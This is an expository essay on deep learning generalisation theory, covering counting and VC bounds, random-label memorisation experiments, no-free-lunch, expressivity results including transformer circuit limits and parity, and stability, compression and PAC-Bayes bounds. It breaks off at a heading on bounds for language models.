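# Why Gradient-Trained Neural Networks Generalise: What Theory Explains and What It Does Not

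## Why is it surprising that trained networks generalise?

A machine learning model generalises if it performs well on data that was not used to train it. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, for example, is useful only if it can sort photographs that nobody has labelled yet. Neural networks, the models behind most current artificial intelligence, usually generalise, although the statistical theory developed for simpler models gives little reason to expect it.

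A neural network is a function f(x; θ). It takes an input x, say the pixel values of an image, and passes it through layers of simple arithmetic to an output, say one score for each possible label. The numbers θ are its parameters, or weights, and they fix what each layer computes. The architecture is the wiring, which stays the same throughout. To train the network, an engineer collects n labelled examples, the training set, and chooses a loss L(θ), which measures how badly the outputs match the labels on average. Gradient descent then lowers the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss in the direction of each parameter, and the algorithm takes many small steps downhill:

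θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The starting values are random, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Most practitioners compute each step from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that whoever runs this process can record every weight and every gradient. It is hard to work out what so many interacting numbers will do.

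To find out how well the result generalises, the engineer tries it on a test set, labelled examples that training never touched. The generalisation gap is the model's average loss on new data minus its average loss on the training data. When the task is to pick a label, the natural loss to report is the error rate, the fraction of wrong answers, which lies between 0 and 1. (Training itself uses a smoother substitute, because an error rate has no useful slope.)

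### What counting gives

If a function is chosen before anyone sees the data, its mistakes on n examples behave like n tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, implies that the probability of its training error being more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²), which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

Training breaks the condition that the function came first, since it selects a function precisely because its training error is low. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each: with enough poor archers in the line, one of them will hit the bullseye by luck. The classical remedy is to demand that no function in the whole collection be misleading. If the collection holds H functions, the chance that at least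 one of them misleads by more than ε is at most H times the cap for a single function. Set that product equal to a small probability d, solve for ε, and the finite-class bound follows. With probability at least 1 − d, every function in the collection satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √( (ln H + ln(1/d)) / (2n) )

where "test error" means the expected error on new data. The proof assumes that the n examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the new data come from the same one.

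The bound depends on H only through its logarithm, so a collection a thousand times larger adds only about 7 to the numerator. For networks, even the logarithm is too large for the bound to be useful. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a network on a computer belongs to a finite collection, because each weight occupies a fixed number of bits. A million 32-bit parameters make 32 million bits, so H is 2 to the power 32 million and ln H is about 22 million. With 50,000 training examples, the square root comes to about 15, although the gap it bounds cannot exceed 1. It would take 11 million examples to bring the bound below 1, and over a billion to bring it down to 0.1. With 50,000 examples, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only for networks with about 45 parameters or fewer.

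Theorists call such a bound vacuous. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a guarantee that a network will misclassify fewer than 500% of new handwritten digits.

Counting bit patterns overcounts, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is based instead on the patterns of labels that a collection of functions can produce on a finite sample. Even an infinite collection can produce only finitely many, and a function's training error depends only on the pattern it produces. The VC dimension is the largest number of points on which the collection can produce every possible pattern of two labels. For straight lines in the plane it is 3, because a line can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points can be split in all sixteen. When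 the VC dimension is far below n, a low training error is evidence of generalisation, because the collection could not have fitted most patterns of labels. For networks, the VC dimension grows roughly in line with the number of parameters. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives the resulting bound on the gap between training and test error as of order √(P ln P / n) for P parameters. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, that is about 17 before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The gap cannot exceed 1, so this bound does not explain why such networks generalise either.

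A vacuous bound leaves open whether the gap between training and test error is large or small. In the mid-2010s, researchers could still hope that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of the collection, and that counting only the functions in that part would give a useful bound.

### Random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested that hope by replacing the label of every training image with a random one and training standard networks with the same settings used for the true labels. Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The networks for these runs were reduced versions of two well-known image models, Inception and AlexNet, and some plain multilayer perceptrons. Each had between 24 and 35 parameters per training image. The larger runs used Inception v3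 on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes.

| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 50.51% |
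| Perceptron, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Test accuracy on random labels must be at chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, because the labels have no relationship to the images. The training accuracy column is more surprising because it shows that the networks memorised the random labels. On CIFAR-10, this took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true labels.

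Zhang and colleagues then corrupted the images by shuffling their pixels, first in the same way for every image and then differently for each one, and finally replaced the images with random noise. The networks fitted the training data in every case. They fitted noise even faster than real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images lie farther apart than photographs of similar things. As the team corrupted more of the labels, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily towards chance, so at moderate corruption a network could fit the wrong labels and still learn from the remaining signal.

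The paper also contains a proof that memorising takes few weights. A two-layer network with 2n + k weights can reproduce any labels on n distinct inputs of k numbers each. The construction uses k weights to project every input onto a line, and n more to place the threshold of one hidden unit just below each of the n resulting points. The units switch on one after another along the line, so the last n weights can be solved for one at a time, starting from the lowest point. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, this comes to about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception.

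Regularisers, which discourage complicated solutions, explain only part of this generalisation. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout switches off random units during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images. When Zhang and colleagues turned these off, the small Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 77.84% to 59.80%, and augmentation alone recovered most of the loss. But even 59.80% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so most of the generalisation still needs another explanation. Nor did regularisers reliably prevent memorising. With dropout and weight decay on, Inception v3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. Zhang and colleagues report one exception but do not investigate it. AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels, so there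 the regulariser did limit what the network could memorise.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) explain in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* that a measure that comes out the same on true and random labels cannot account for the difference in generalisation between them. The small Inception network had a gap between training and test accuracy of 14 points on true labels and 90 on random ones, with the same architecture, algorithm and settings. A valid bound on the gap that depends only on those things has to hold in both cases, so it cannot be below about 90 points.

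VC dimension falls at once, because it is a property of the architecture. So does Rademacher complexity, which for a collection of functions h and inputs x₁, …, xₙ is

E_σ [ sup_h (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here the σᵢ are random labels of +1 or −1, and the formula averages the best match that any function in the collection achieves with them. The experiment comes close to measuring this average directly, and the result is near 1, the maximum. Uniform stability, a property of the training algorithm, also fails to explain generalisation. It is the largest change in the loss on any input, over all training sets, that swapping one training example can cause. A network that memorises random labels must change its prediction for an example when that example's label changes. Because the definition covers every training set, this instability rules out a useful uniform stability bound for the algorithm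 on real data too.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues does not rule out measures that depend on the true labels or on the particular function that training found, such as the size of the final weights. They did doubt, however, that the weight-based bounds published at the time explained much.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this required rethinking generalisation. He shows that a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that predicts from similarity to the training examples, also fits corrupted CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably well. This shows that the behaviour is not unique to neural networks, but it does not explain the behaviour in either model. He also points to long-standing bounds that depend on how probable each function was considered before training, rather than on the size of the whole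 collection of functions. These bounds can be non-vacuous even for very large networks. Wilson agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not describe what networks do, but disputes that the problem is new. He has a point, since *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces awareness of it back to work by Peter Bartlett in 1996.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, a result from the 1990s usually credited to David Wolpert, limits every possible answer to this question. It applies to a finite set of inputs, each given one of two labels. Averaged over all possible labellings, every learning algorithm, including gradient descent on a deep network, has an error rate of exactly one half on inputs outside its training set, the same as random guessing. This is because, for any such input, half of the labellings that agree with the training examples give it one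 label and half give it the other, so any prediction is right half the time.

Seldin gives an everyday example. Suppose a learner must predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, and the learner sees n random draws. If it can choose from every possible rule, it can always find one with zero training error. But at least half the students remain unseen, and the learner can only guess for them, so its expected error is at least a quarter.

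Learning works only because real tasks are not random draws from all possible labellings. But the theorem implies that an algorithm that beats chance on some labellings does worse than chance on others. Success therefore depends on whether the task suits the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one function over another when both fit the training data. An explanation that mentions only the architecture and gradient descent would apply to every labelling, so it would be false. An explanation that mentions only the data also fails, because there are always functions that fit the same data but generalise badly. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) observes that for realistic networks one can explicitly construct a function with almost no training error and a test error near one half.

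This also shows where the classical bounds stop being informative. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines a generalisation bound so that its allowance for the gap between training and test error cannot depend on the distribution of the data. This does no harm for a small collection of functions, because the bound still depends on the data through the training error, which is high if no function in the collection fits well. But a network that can fit anything has zero training error on every task, so the bound no longer depends on the data at all. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, write that one may be able to deduce "nothing at all" about test performance from training performance.

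### What an explanation might supply

Some people who ask why networks generalise want a guarantee, meaning a theorem that caps the test error with a stated probability. A tight guarantee is easy to get from held-out data. If 10,000 test images played no part in choosing the network, the guarantee has to cover only that one network, and with 95% probability the true error exceeds the measured error by at most 1.2 percentage points. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) derives guarantees this way. But Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, a researcher at Google Brain, told Communications of the ACM that such a measurement is "essentially silent" as an explanation. It is harder to derive a guarantee from the training data and the trained network alone.

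A quantitative prediction is a number we calculate before measuring. For example, we might predict that a given architecture, trained on a given amount of data, will misclassify 14% of new images. Unlike an upper bound, the prediction can be too low in one run and too high in the next and still be good science, provided it is close on average. Simon and colleagues prioritise accurate predictions of this kind over worst-case bounds. A formula can predict well for years before anyone knows why it holds.

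A mechanism is an explanation of how training on this data finds a function that generalises to new inputs, even though many functions that fit the data equally well do not. It may not give a number, but experimenters can still test it by changing the proposed cause and checking whether generalisation changes too. For the networks of 2016, a mechanism has to explain how the same training procedure, with the same settings, finds the regularity in the true labels and memorises the random ones.

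## What can a network represent, and what can training find?

Training can only find functions that the architecture can represent. An architecture's expressivity is the range of functions it can compute across all choices of weights. Simon and colleagues count expressivity among the earliest theoretical questions in machine learning. The random-label experiments show that standard image networks are highly expressive. Theorems on expressivity establish how much a network of a given size and shape can compute, and a separate body of theory covers whether gradient descent can find the weights needed.

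### Universal approximation

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units, applied to an input x of d numbers:

F(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function σ, the activation. In 1989 George Cybenko proved a universal approximation theorem for any continuous σ(z) that tends to 0 as z → −∞ and to 1 as z → ∞. For every continuous function g on the cube [0,1]^d and every ε > 0, some network of this form stays within ε of g at every point of the cube. In 1993 Leshno and colleagues showed that a continuous activation works if and only if it is not a polynomial (recounted in Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026, *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*). A polynomial activation of degree p fails because a sum of such units never has a degree above p, however many are added. The common activation ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), works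 because it is not a polynomial.

With one input, a direct construction shows how many units the theorem's approximation can take. If the slope of g never exceeds ρ, we can divide the interval [0,1] into pieces of width ε/ρ and place a unit at each boundary that switches from 0 to 1 there. Each unit's output weight is the change in g since the previous boundary. The network then computes a staircase that stays within ε of g, using about ρ/ε units. With d inputs, the same idea needs a grid of cells. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) puts their number at about (ρ/ε)^d. If ρ/ε is 10, one input needs ten cells and ten inputs need ten billion. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

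The theorem itself does not specify how large the network must be, and its proof does not involve gradient descent. Setting the weights of the staircase also requires knowing g at every boundary, whereas a learner has only a limited number of examples, at points it did not choose.

### Functions that escape the curse

In 1993 Andrew Barron identified a class of functions for which the number of units need not grow exponentially with d. A Fourier representation writes a function as a sum of waves, f(x) = ∫ e^(iw·x) f̃(w) dw, where the vector w gives a wave's direction and frequency and |f̃(w)| gives its strength. The Barron norm adds up the strengths, weighted by frequency:

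‖f‖_B = ∫ ‖w‖ |f̃(w)| dw

If this is finite, then for any probability distribution μ on a ball of radius r there is a one-hidden-layer network F with m + 1 sigmoidal units such that

∫ (F(x) − f(x))² μ(dx) ≤ 4r²‖f‖_B² / m

The proof uses the Fourier formula to write f, up to a constant, as an average over infinitely many hidden units. If we draw m of these units at random, the expected squared error of their average falls as 1/m, for the same reason that an opinion poll's precision depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country. Since the error is that small on average, it must be at least that small for some draw.

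Barron's bound can still depend on the dimension through the norm. For the bell-shaped function exp(−π‖x‖²), Zhao calculates a norm of at most √(2πd). On a ball of radius 1, the bound then guarantees a mean squared error of 0.01 with about 250,000 units for 100 inputs, and with ten times as many for 1,000 inputs. A grid would need far more. A wave with q times the frequency has q times the norm, so the bound requires q² times as many units for the same error. Many continuous functions have no finite Barron norm, and the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

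Barron's theorem also does not cover training. Zhao describes a greedy version of the proof that adds one unit at a time, always choosing the one that reduces the error most, and reaches the same 1/m rate. But finding the best unit requires a search over continuous weights, which can be hard.

### What depth adds

One hidden layer is enough in principle. More layers can save a great many units, and the standard example, due to Matus Telgarsky, starts from the tent map:

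τ(x) = 2x for 0 ≤ x ≤ ½, 2(1 − x) for ½ < x ≤ 1, and 0 elsewhere

Three ReLU units compute the tent function τ(x) = σ(2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½)). The function stretches each half of [0,1] over the whole interval, so feeding its output into a second copy produces a complete tent on each half. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k copies give a sawtooth with 2^k straight pieces from 3k units. Twenty copies use 60 units and produce over a million pieces. The graph of a network with a single hidden layer of m ReLU units can bend at most m times, so such a network would need over a million units to produce the same sawtooth.

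Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, proves that a shallow network can need far more units than a deep one even if it is allowed some errors. Adding two functions with s and t straight pieces gives at most s + t pieces, while composing them can give up to st. A network with l layers of m ReLU units therefore has at most (2m)^l pieces. The proof uses 2^k evenly spaced points on a line, labelled 0 and 1 in turn, and classifies each by whether the output reaches ½. The classification given by a function with t pieces can change at most 2t − 1 times along the line. If t is much smaller than the number of points, most points fall in long runs where the classification stays the same while the labels alternate, and at least a third of the points in each such run are misclassified. For k = 43, a network with two units in each of 86 layers makes no errors, but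 a two-layer network needs more than 524,288 units in a layer to get its error below one sixth.

*The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2016) constructs a function that a small network with two hidden layers can compute. A network with only one hidden layer cannot approximate this function to better than a fixed accuracy unless its width is exponential in the number of inputs.

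These theorems measure a network's size by counting units. The result changes if we measure the size of its weights instead. The compact sawtooth depends on multiplying weights from layer to layer. Each tent doubles the slope, so the sawtooth has slopes of 2^k, and Telgarsky warned that an analysis based on slopes could erase the benefit of depth. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) shows that this happens for ReLU networks with one input. The paper uses a norm based on the products of absolute weights along the paths from input to output. Adding depth enlarges the class of functions with norm at most 1 by no more than a fixed factor, however many layers there are.

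This is a serious objection to using depth separation to explain why deep networks work. An engineer fixes the number of units before training starts, so there is no reason to expect training to use as few as possible. If training favours small weights, a deep network may be no more likely than a shallow one to learn a sawtooth.

### Transformers and written steps

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has the same number of layers however long its input is. It reads a sequence of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention replaces the list at each position with a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. Each layer handles all positions in parallel, so a longer input requires more computation but no more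 sequential steps.

Theorists compare what a network can represent with what Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, can compute. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a fixed-depth transformer whose arithmetic uses about log n bits, where n is the input length, can solve only problems in TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines how such proofs construct a small constant-depth circuit for each operation in a layer and then stack the circuits. Averaging n numbers is the operation that requires majority gates.

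Precision matters because uniform attention over n positions gives each a weight of 1/n. With a constant number of bits, that weight rounds to zero once n is large, and the transformer can then compute only functions in AC⁰. Unlimited precision would make it more powerful, but no real computer has it. Most theorists assume about log n bits, which is enough to add and round sensibly.

TC⁰ includes multiplication, division and sorting. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) gives state tracking as the kind of problem that is probably outside TC⁰. For example, finding the final order of five cups after a long list of rearrangements is among the hardest problems in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates and a depth that grows like log n. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has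 proved it. The limit also applies only when one network must handle inputs of every length, because a large enough network could store all the answers for any single length.

A transformer can get around its fixed depth by writing intermediate tokens and reading them back, a practice known as chain of thought. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey collects what each amount of writing allows:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | Bits of precision | What the transformer can compute |
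|---|---|---|
| none | constant | only problems in AC⁰ |
| none | about log n | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | about log n | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| proportional to n | about log n | everything computable in linear time, nothing beyond quadratic time |
| polynomial in n | about log n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| unlimited | about log n | whatever a Turing machine can compute |

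The transformer reaches the larger classes by simulating a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, which moves a head along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. Each token records one step of the machine, so the earlier tokens serve as the tape. To take the next step, the transformer adds up the past head movements to find the current position, finds the last step when the head was there, and reads the symbol written then.

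Merrill and Sabharwal's proof of the polynomial-time result uses a simplified attention that averages only the highest-scoring positions. Real models use softmax, which gives every position some weight. Jiang and colleagues closed part of this gap in 2026 by proving the result in the last row of the table for softmax attention. In 2025, Bavandpour and colleagues proved lower bounds on the number of written steps needed for a range of natural algorithmic problems.

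### Parity: easy to represent, hard to find

None of these results concerns learning, and parity shows how much harder a function can be to learn than to represent. In one example, each input is 100 random bits, and its label is 1 if the bits in an unknown subset S sum to an odd number and 0 otherwise. If S has 50 members, a network can compute the label by dividing the sum by 64 and applying the tent map six times. This takes 18 units and about 240 weights.

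Gradient descent has great difficulty finding those weights. To see why, we can write each bit and label as +1 or −1, so that the label y is the product of the bits in S.

1. For the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)², the gradient for one weight is the average of (f − y)g, where g(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. The subset S enters only through the average of y·g, the correlation between the parity and g.
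2. Two different parities are uncorrelated, because their product is another parity, which averages to zero. The 2^100 possible parities therefore behave like perpendicular axes, and by Pythagoras the squared correlations of g with all of them add up to the average of g². Scale g so that this is 1.
3. The squared correlation with a typical parity is then 2^−100, so the correlation itself is about 2^−50. The gradient is almost the same whichever subset is the hidden one.
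4. Suppose the learner sees each average only to within a tolerance of 0.001, roughly the sampling error in a batch of a million examples. At most a million parities can have a correlation with g above that tolerance. For all the others, zero is an acceptable answer, and the learner finds out only that S is not among the million.

Theorists call each such request for an approximate average a statistical query, a notion Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. There are about 10^30 candidate subsets. A network with a billion weights makes a billion queries per training step, which together eliminate at most 10^15 candidates, so training could take around 10^15 steps. If only three bits matter, there are 161,700 candidates, and the argument no longer implies that training must be slow. The difficulty of such targets therefore depends on how many input directions they involve.

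Around 110 examples almost always determine S, so the difficulty is not a shortage of data. Each example is a linear equation, in arithmetic modulo 2, about which bits belong to S, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds S quickly. But elimination uses individual examples exactly, while a statistical query returns only an approximate average. A proof that covers SGD itself needs more care than this argument, because the error in a real batch's gradient comes from particular labelled examples and carries some information about S.

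Labels for intermediate steps remove the statistical-query obstacle. Suppose each training example also shows the running product zⱼ after the first j hidden bits, starting from z₀ = 1. To predict zⱼ from zⱼ₋₁, a learner only has to identify the jth hidden bit. If it uses the model Σᵢ wᵢ zⱼ₋₁xᵢ with all weights initially zero, the gradient for wᵢ is −1 when i is the right bit and zero on average for the other 99, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 identifies the bit. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 105 examples are enough to identify all fifty bits with 99% probability. This model has the multiplication built in, which a general network would have to learn, so the calculation shows only that the labels remove this particular obstacle.

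Training becomes easier because the intermediate steps are labelled. The original argument still applies to a network that writes intermediate steps but receives a label only for the final answer, because it covers any function f that gradient descent trains on y alone. Written steps can therefore allow a transformer to represent a solution without making that solution easier to find.

### Why expressivity does not explain generalisation

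Expressivity results are most useful for showing that something is impossible. If NC¹ really is larger than TC⁰, a fixed-depth transformer with log n bits of precision cannot solve the cup problem in one pass at every length, whatever data it is trained on. It might still do well at the lengths it was trained on, and perhaps at some longer ones.

A proof that a network can represent a function is much weaker evidence about generalisation, because such proofs apply equally to functions that generalise and functions that do not. A network with 18 units can compute the true rule behind 50,000 examples of the parity problem. Zhang and colleagues' construction gives a network with about 100,100 weights that fits the same examples as a lookup table, with no reason to expect it to do better than guessing on new ones. A large enough architecture can represent either function, and the theorems of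 Cybenko, Barron and Telgarsky give no reason to expect the rule rather than the table.

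## Can a proof guarantee test performance?

The finite-class bound gives the same allowance for the parity rule as for the lookup table. To help explain generalisation, a theorem would have to give a small allowance for the rule and a large one for the table.

### Uniform convergence

The finite-class and VC bounds are both instances of uniform convergence, which caps the largest gap anywhere in a collection of functions. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of a training set S,

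sup_h | test error of h − error of h on S | ≤ ε

Whichever function training selects, its gap is then at most ε. After the random-label experiments, theorists tried to shrink the collection to networks that gradient descent reaches, usually by measuring the trained weights. A typical bound, from Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues, has an allowance that grows with

‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖ · D / (γ√n)

Here ‖Wₖ‖ is the largest factor by which layer k can stretch its input, and D measures how far the weights have moved from their starting values. The margin, γ, is how far the right label's score exceeds the next-highest score on the training examples.

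*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) tests whether such bounds shrink with more data, as test error does. The experiment trained five-layer networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST, updating on one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the bounds rose as n^0.68, because the norms in the numerator grew faster than √n. With ten times as much data, test error fell by a factor of about 2.7 and the bounds grew almost fivefold. The bounds scaled better with n when the batches were larger. The problem would be less fundamental if the margins were distorted only around the training data, but Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), reports no strong evidence that they are.

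Nagarajan and Kolter showed that, in at least one case, a better measure of the weights would not fix the bounds. They considered the smallest collection of functions that could possibly work, which contains only those the algorithm outputs on typical training sets, and constructed a task on which even this collection gives a nearly vacuous bound.

Each input in the task has two parts. The first is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector with squared length 1/n. The second is very high-dimensional Gaussian noise with an average squared length of 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example, which adds y times the input to the weights. After n examples, the weights on the first part are 2nu, and the weights on the second part are the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

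- On a new input, the first part contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y to the output. The noise contributes a random amount, with a standard deviation of about 1 if there are 1,000 times as many noise dimensions as examples. The classifier therefore errs on fewer than one new input in 10,000.
- On a training input, the input's own noise is already in the weights and contributes about 32y more, so the output is about 36y.
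- If we reverse the sign of the noise in that training input, the output becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, which is wrong.

So a classifier with almost no test error misclassifies every example in the mirrored training set S′. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is exactly as likely a draw as S. Under uniform convergence, we can exclude a fraction δ of training sets, but we must exclude the same sets for every classifier. If δ is at most a quarter, at least half of all training sets remain together with their mirror images. For any such pair, the classifier trained on S has a test error near 0 and an error of 1 on S′, so ε must be close to 1.

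Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate two classes that lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and flipped its label. The trained network misclassified all of these points, although its test error kept falling as they added training data. The decision boundary had bulges around the training points that were too small to matter for a random test point.

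This does not prove that uniform convergence fails for every deep network, because the theorem covers specially built tasks and the ReLU result is an experiment on one such task. Training used no explicit regularisation, and the paper leaves open whether weight decay would make the bounds useful. The argument also relies on the error on S′ being far above the test error. That gap is harmless, since a guarantee only has to rule out a test error far above the training error. The argument would not apply to a theorem that bounded the gap only in that second direction, but existing proofs bound both directions at once, and Nagarajan and Kolter see no easy way to separate them.

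### Stability

Another approach uses uniform stability instead of collections. Uniform stability is the largest change in loss that swapping one training example can cause. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, use a version that averages over the algorithm's random choices, and prove that the expected generalisation gap cannot exceed it. In the proof, they swap one training example for a fresh one, z, and retrain. The new model's loss on z is a training loss, and the old model's loss on z is a test loss, so the expected gap is the average change in loss on z caused by the swap.

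To bound that effect for SGD, we can run the algorithm on two training sets that differ in one example, making the same random choices in both runs. At each step, the chance of drawing the example that differs is 1/n. Such a draw pushes the two sets of weights apart by at most 2αL, where α is the learning rate and L caps the size of the gradient. All other draws use the same example in both runs. If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and the learning rate is not too large, these shared steps never increase the distance. Adding up the pushes gives

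expected gap ≤ (2L²/n) · (sum of all learning rates)

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so a shared step can also drive the runs apart, by a factor of up to 1 + αβ, where β caps how quickly the gradient changes from place to place. With a constant learning rate these factors compound. If αβ is 0.01, a thousand steps can multiply a small difference by about 21,000. Hardt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the learning rate at step t to be at most c/t. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap after T steps is then at most of order

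T^(βc/(βc+1)) / n

With 100 passes through 50,000 examples, one example at a time, T is 5 million. Ignoring constants, the formula gives about 0.045 if βc is 1 and about 21, which is vacuous, if βc is 9.

Real training rarely meets these conditions. A rate of c/t falls a thousandfold in the first thousand steps, but practitioners usually keep the learning rate much higher for much longer. The gradient of a ReLU network has jumps, so no finite β exists, and L is finite only if something limits the size of the weights.

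The random-label experiments raise a more basic problem for Hardt and colleagues' conclusion that short training is enough to prevent overfitting. Memorising random labels took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones, so training time hardly distinguishes the two cases. Because the bound grows more slowly than the number of steps, its value for random labels is less than that factor times its value for true labels, given the same worst-case constants.

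### Counting bits of description

The finite-class bound treats all H functions alike, but the proof does not require this. Suppose that before seeing any data we agree on a code that assigns each function h a string of K(h) bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. A standard result, Kraft's inequality, then implies that the numbers 2^(−K(h)) add up to at most 1. So we can give each function its own share, d · 2^(−K(h)), of the permitted failure probability d. Setting Hoeffding's e^(−2nε²) equal to that share and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − d and for every function at once,

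test error ≤ training error + √( (K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n) )

K(h) ln 2 replaces ln H, so the size of the collection no longer appears in the formula. A network from an enormous collection can still have a small allowance if its own description is short.

With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the allowance is below 0.1 only if the description is shorter than about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. A description of 10,000 bits gives an allowance of about 0.26. The small Inception network has about 1.6 million weights, which take about 52 million bits to store at full precision, so its description would have to shrink by a factor of about 36,000 to reach 1,440 bits.

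Unlike VC dimension, this bound can give different guarantees for random and true labels. Almost every random labelling of 50,000 images in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits to specify, because random labels have no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Any network that reproduces them needs a description about that long, which makes the allowance 1.07. True labels might allow a much shorter description, which would make the allowance small.

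Engineers find short descriptions by restricting training. They can fix the random starting weights and a few hundred random directions in advance, train only the distances to move along those directions, and round each distance to a few bits. The recipe for generating the random numbers counts as part of the code, so it adds nothing to the length of the description. Lotfi and colleagues combined this kind of compression with adaptive rounding in their 2022 paper "PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization". Their bounds apply to the error rate of the compressed image classifiers and can be calculated from the training data alone.

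### PAC-Bayes bounds

A code has to specify one exact function. But if small changes to the weights hardly affect the predictions, most of the digits in each weight are wasted. A PAC-Bayes bound takes advantage of this by covering a probability distribution Q over networks. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state the usual form. Choose a prior distribution P before seeing the data. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

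average test error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks drawn from Q. If Q puts all its probability on one function and P gives that function probability 2^(−K), the divergence is K ln 2, and the bound reduces to the compression bound, apart from a slightly different logarithm.

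Spreading Q out can make the divergence much smaller. Suppose the prior for a weight is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the network still works when that weight varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The divergence is then about 2.3 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), or 3.3 bits, compared with the 32 bits needed to store the weight exactly.

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this idea to obtain the first useful bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They used SGD to train a network of about 470,000 weights to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images. They then adjusted the centre and spread of Q to make the bound as small as possible. The resulting bound on the error rate, computed without held-out data, was 16%, and the measured error was about 3%. The divergence was about 5,100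 nats, or roughly a hundredth of a nat per weight. With random labels, the divergence rose to about 200,000 nats and the bound was vacuous. The guarantee applies to a randomised network that draws new weights from Q for every prediction, not to the network that SGD produced.

### Bounds for language models

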